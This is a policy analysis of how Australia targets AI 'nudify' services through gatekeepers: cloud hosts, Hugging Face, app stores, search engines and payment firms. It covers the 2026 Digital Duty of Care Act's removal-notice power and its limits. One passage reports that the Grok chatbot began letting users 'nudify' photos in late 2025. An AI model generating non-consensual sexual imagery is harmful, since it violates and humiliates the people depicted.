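Nudify services depend on a few large companies. In July 2025 the online publication Indicator examined 85 nudify websites. It found that 62 relied on Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and 54 let users sign in with a Google account. App stores, search engines, payment companies and AI model hosts are also gatekeepers, because they lead users to the tools or keep them running.

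Gatekeepers such as app stores and search engines are easier for a regulator to target than nudify providers. Google has staff, revenue and a reputation in Australia, and it can't respond to an order by blocking all Australians, as the nudify companies did, without giving up a profitable market. eSafety also doesn't need to find out who owns a nudify site before asking a search engine to stop linking to it. But app stores and search engines can only make a service harder to find, and the service keeps running.

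In June 2025, before she warned her first nudify provider, Inman Grant described app stores and devices as chokepoints where companies should carry more responsibility for safety, though she was talking about children's access to harmful material in general. She later said that the industry codes, which also cover search engines and device makers, would protect children "across the tech ecosystem", according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*. In June 2026 she added "preventing monetisation" to the list of things regulators should aim to do about nudify services, but she did not order any payment company to act and had no legal power to do so.

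### Model hosts

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models that other people can download and build into their own products. In November 2025 eSafety announced that the company had changed its terms of use after the office raised concerns that Australians were misusing some of the models to make child sexual exploitation material.

Anyone who uploads a model must now take steps to reduce the risk of people using it to make such material. Hugging Face has to enforce this rule when it learns of a breach. If it doesn't, it could face a fine of up to A$49.5 million, the maximum at the time of the announcement.

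A single model can power many nudify services, so a change at this level could in principle do more than withdrawing any one website. But Hugging Face has to enforce the terms only once it becomes aware of a problem, and removing a model doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. The change also concerns images of children, so a model used only to undress adult women would not obviously break the new terms.

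### App stores and search engines

Apple and Google had rules against sexual apps of this kind well before 2026. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, checked whether the companies were enforcing these rules. Its researchers searched both stores for nudify apps and tested them on AI-generated pictures of clothed women. They found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show the women nude or barely dressed, and many of these apps were in both stores. Apple then removed 28 apps and Google suspended several.

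The apps had about 705 million downloads worldwide and US$117 million in revenue, according to estimates that the group took from an analytics firm. These totals are a poor guide to how many fake nudes people made, because many of the apps were general image or video tools, and the download count includes people who used them for other things, such as animating a holiday photo. Apple and Google take a commission on sales through their stores, so they were earning money from apps that broke the stores' own rules. When the group checked again in April, it found that searches in the stores were still leading users to apps that could make fake nudes.

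Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps, which put one person's face on another person's body, and found that 109 of them (70%) could make fake nudes. An app store that removed only the apps that advertise undressing would miss most of these 109.

Search engines matter more for websites, which aren't distributed through app stores. eSafety could already send search engines delisting notices before the 2026 Act. It didn't need to send one against the Argentina-based provider, so that case doesn't show how quickly a search engine would act or how much traffic the site would lose.

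### From a promised ban to the 2026 Act

In July 2025, before the government acted, independent federal MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill to amend the Criminal Code, with penalties of up to 15 years in prison, as The Nightly's *Deepfake abuse app ban* reported. The bill targeted people who obtain or supply AI tools designed to make child abuse material.

On 2 September 2025 the communications minister, Anika Wells, promised to work closely with industry to restrict access to nudify services and undetectable stalking tools, according to MLex's *Australian government to restrict access to 'nudify' services* (2025). The government called this a ban but had not settled how it would work. When a journalist asked whether the apps would be removed from stores or restricted by age, Wells replied that it "might look different for every different app" (Australian Government, *Doorstop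 Canberra*).

Chaney's bill would have created a criminal offence, while the government's plan put the burden on technology companies and didn't create a new crime for users. A criminal offence can punish an Australian who has the tool, including a teenager, but it is hard to enforce against a company in another country. The bill would also have left a gap for tools marketed as being for pictures of adult women.

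Criminal law already covers much of what users do. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, reports that the maximum sentence for sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult is six years, or seven if the offender also made it, and that Victoria has its own offence of producing one.

The promised power became part of a much larger reform. An independent review of the Online Safety Act had recommended a digital duty of care, which would make online services responsible for preventing harm instead of only removing harmful posts. The government released its response to the review on 14 April 2026 (Australian Government, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, 2026). It published a draft bill in September and gave the public about two weeks to comment.

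Parliament passed the bill on 25 November 2026 following a deal between the government and the Greens (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*), nearly 15 months after the promise of a ban. Wells called it the "most seismic and significant online safety reform" the country had known.

The wider duty takes effect in a year, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). The nudify powers started much sooner. Under the September draft, they would begin the day after royal assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law, and by 4 December Telecompaper reported that they were in effect.

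### How a removal notice works

Under the September draft from the Department of Infrastructure, eSafety first needs reasonable grounds to believe that an app or website was designed predominantly to generate fake nude material, or is predominantly used for that. The second test stops a provider from escaping by calling its product a fashion tool or a photo editor.

The draft section does not mention the age of the user or of the person in the photo. This is a change from the codes and standards, which did nothing to stop an adult from making a fake nude of another adult.

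eSafety then sends a removal notice to an app store or a search engine. It can require the company to remove the app, remove links to the app or website, or remove advertising for it, information about it and access to it. The company has 24 hours to comply, unless eSafety allows longer, and must do as much as it is capable of doing.

The maximum penalty in the draft is 6,000 penalty units, which for a company is A$10.92 million at the rate since July 2026 (6,000 × 5 × A$364). This is a fifth of the maximum for breaching an industry standard and small for Apple or Google, but under general federal law each further day of non-compliance can count as a separate breach. eSafety can also issue a formal warning.

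The Administrative Review Tribunal can review the merits of a decision to issue a notice. Under the tribunal's general rules, anyone whose interests a decision affects may apply, so both the app's developer and the store should be able to. The draft also required eSafety to report how many of these notices it issues each year. That would give the public at least one regular figure, even if the office still keeps the services' names secret.

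The House of Representatives amended the bill, and the Senate committee that examined it in November still listed removal notices for fake nude material among the bill's main provisions. Telecompaper's account of the Act includes the same test of predominant design or use, but refers to "removal and blocking notices", while the draft's part on fake nudes had only removal notices. The deadline and the fine may also have changed.

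Under the 2021 Act, a blocking notice orders an internet provider to stop its customers from reaching certain material, and eSafety could use one only for extreme violent content. If the new notices work the same way, eSafety can act against the website itself as well as the links to it. If Telecompaper was using "blocking" loosely, people who already know a site's address can still visit it.

### A nudify site, a face-swap app and Grok

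A website that advertises undressing people clearly meets the test, because fake nudes are its only product. eSafety could order search engines to remove links to it even if the owner is abroad, ignores letters or has just bought the site. If the owner moved the service to a new web address, eSafety would probably need a new notice.

A face-swap app is harder to classify. Suppose its developer promotes it for putting friends into film scenes, but it also accepts nude pictures. The app can make fake nudes, as could most of those in the Cornell and Georgetown test, but capability is not part of the legal test. eSafety would need evidence that people mainly use the app to make fake nudes, or that the innocent description is a cover. Advertisements showing undressed women would help prove the latter. The developer holds most of the evidence of use, and the draft section doesn't set a percentage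 at which a use becomes predominant.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, falls outside this category because people also use it to write, search and answer questions. Fake nudes could be a small share of its output even if they numbered in the millions. According to The Nightly's *Social media laws*, Grok began allowing users to "nudify" photos in late 2025, and Wells later cited Inman Grant's intervention as an example of the commissioner's existing powers.

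| Tool | Designed mainly for fake nudes? | Used mainly for fake nudes? | Could eSafety issue a notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated nudify website | Yes | Yes | Yes, to search engines |
| Face-swap app with other uses | Usually not | Depends on the evidence | Only with grounds on design or use |
| Grok | No | Almost certainly not | No |

This leaves the largest companies outside the new power. Parliament had a good reason for this limit, since a notice removing a general chatbot from every app store would also take it away from the great majority who use it lawfully. App stores have been just as reluctant to act on their own. In January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and the social network X from their stores over the images, but both apps stayed.

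The wider duty of care should cover such tools when it begins. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports that it applies to AI chatbot providers, and The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) reports that the bill listed deepfake nudes as seriously harmful material. A chatbot company would have to reduce the risk of its product making these images, while its other features stayed available. The bill's maximum penalty was A$109.2 million, ten times the draft's figure for ignoring a removal notice. Reporting also described a proposal for penalties of 5% of global revenue, and a new right for people to sue platforms whose design harms them.

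Until then, eSafety has to rely on the existing codes and standards for general-purpose tools. The duty of care will eventually replace those codes and standards, including the 2024 standard that drove the UK company out.

### Payment companies

The draft allowed eSafety to send fake nude notices only to app stores and search engines. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* had described the proposed power more broadly, as one to require "online services" to remove nudification apps and websites. Even that wording fits card networks poorly, because they have no app or link to remove. Telecompaper lists only social media, games, apps and AI chatbots under the wider duty, so stopping payments still depends on persuasion.

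In the best-known attempt, 47 US state and territory attorneys general wrote to major search engines and payment companies about sexual deepfakes in August 2025. They asked the payment companies to be more aggressive in identifying sellers of deepfake tools and cutting off their payments. They asked the search engines what they were doing to restrict such content, and pointed out that the engines already limited results for some other dangerous searches. These letters were also requests, but from officials who can sue under their own states' laws.

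Payment companies have rules they could use against nudify services. Since 2021, Mastercard has expected banks to check that sellers of adult content hold documented consent from the people shown. A nudify service can't meet that condition, because the person in the photo typically doesn't know it is being used. As with the app stores, the problem is enforcement, since a seller can describe its business as photo editing when it applies for an account.

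Losing card payments would hurt services that charge for each image or sell subscriptions. It would do less to keep students off free sites, and both of the UK company's original sites were free. But generating images costs money, so a free service needs income, such as from advertising or paid upgrades, and may close or stop offering free images if it loses that income.

Payment pressure can also go much too far. In July 2025, after the Australian group Collective Shout campaigned against games depicting sexual violence, payment companies pressed two online game shops to act. One of them, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including lawful games unrelated to the complaint. A campaign against nudify services would have a narrower target, but a cautious bank could still decide it is simpler to drop every small company that edits pictures of people. A developer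 who loses an account this way has no tribunal to appeal to, unlike one whose app is removed because of an eSafety notice. This is a reason to make any future demand on payment companies formal, with a named service and a right of review.

### Objections to the Act

Most of the public argument was about the duty of care, not the nudify power. The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* opposed the September draft on the grounds that it gave politicians "sweeping powers over lawful speech". The law firm Mallesons warned of a possible chilling effect on free expression. The Senate committee's report also covers concerns about privacy, the burden on businesses and access to lawful services.

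Wells replied that the minister's power to make rules was not new and that the Senate could overturn any rule. The government nevertheless dropped the minister's power to add to the lists of harmful material, The Point reported, and added exclusions for journalism, academic research, entertainment, public health and court proceedings. Wells also said that low-risk small businesses would not be covered, according to So.

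These changes addressed much of the complaint about the duty of care, but the draft's nudify power had its own free-speech problem. eSafety could order a search engine to remove "information about" a nudify app or website. Taken literally, that phrase could cover a news investigation that names the service, or a warning to parents. eSafety has no obvious reason to hide such pages, and a court might read the phrase narrowly, but it would be safer to limit the wording to material that promotes the service or helps people reach it.

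The 24-hour deadline could also harm developers whose apps eSafety has wrongly judged. A tribunal case can take months, so the developer of a face-swap app could lose most of its Australian customers before winning. But there is little to review when a site openly offers to undress people, and every extra day may mean more victims. eSafety could keep the 24-hour deadline for dedicated nudify services and use its discretion to allow longer when the case depends on how people use an app.
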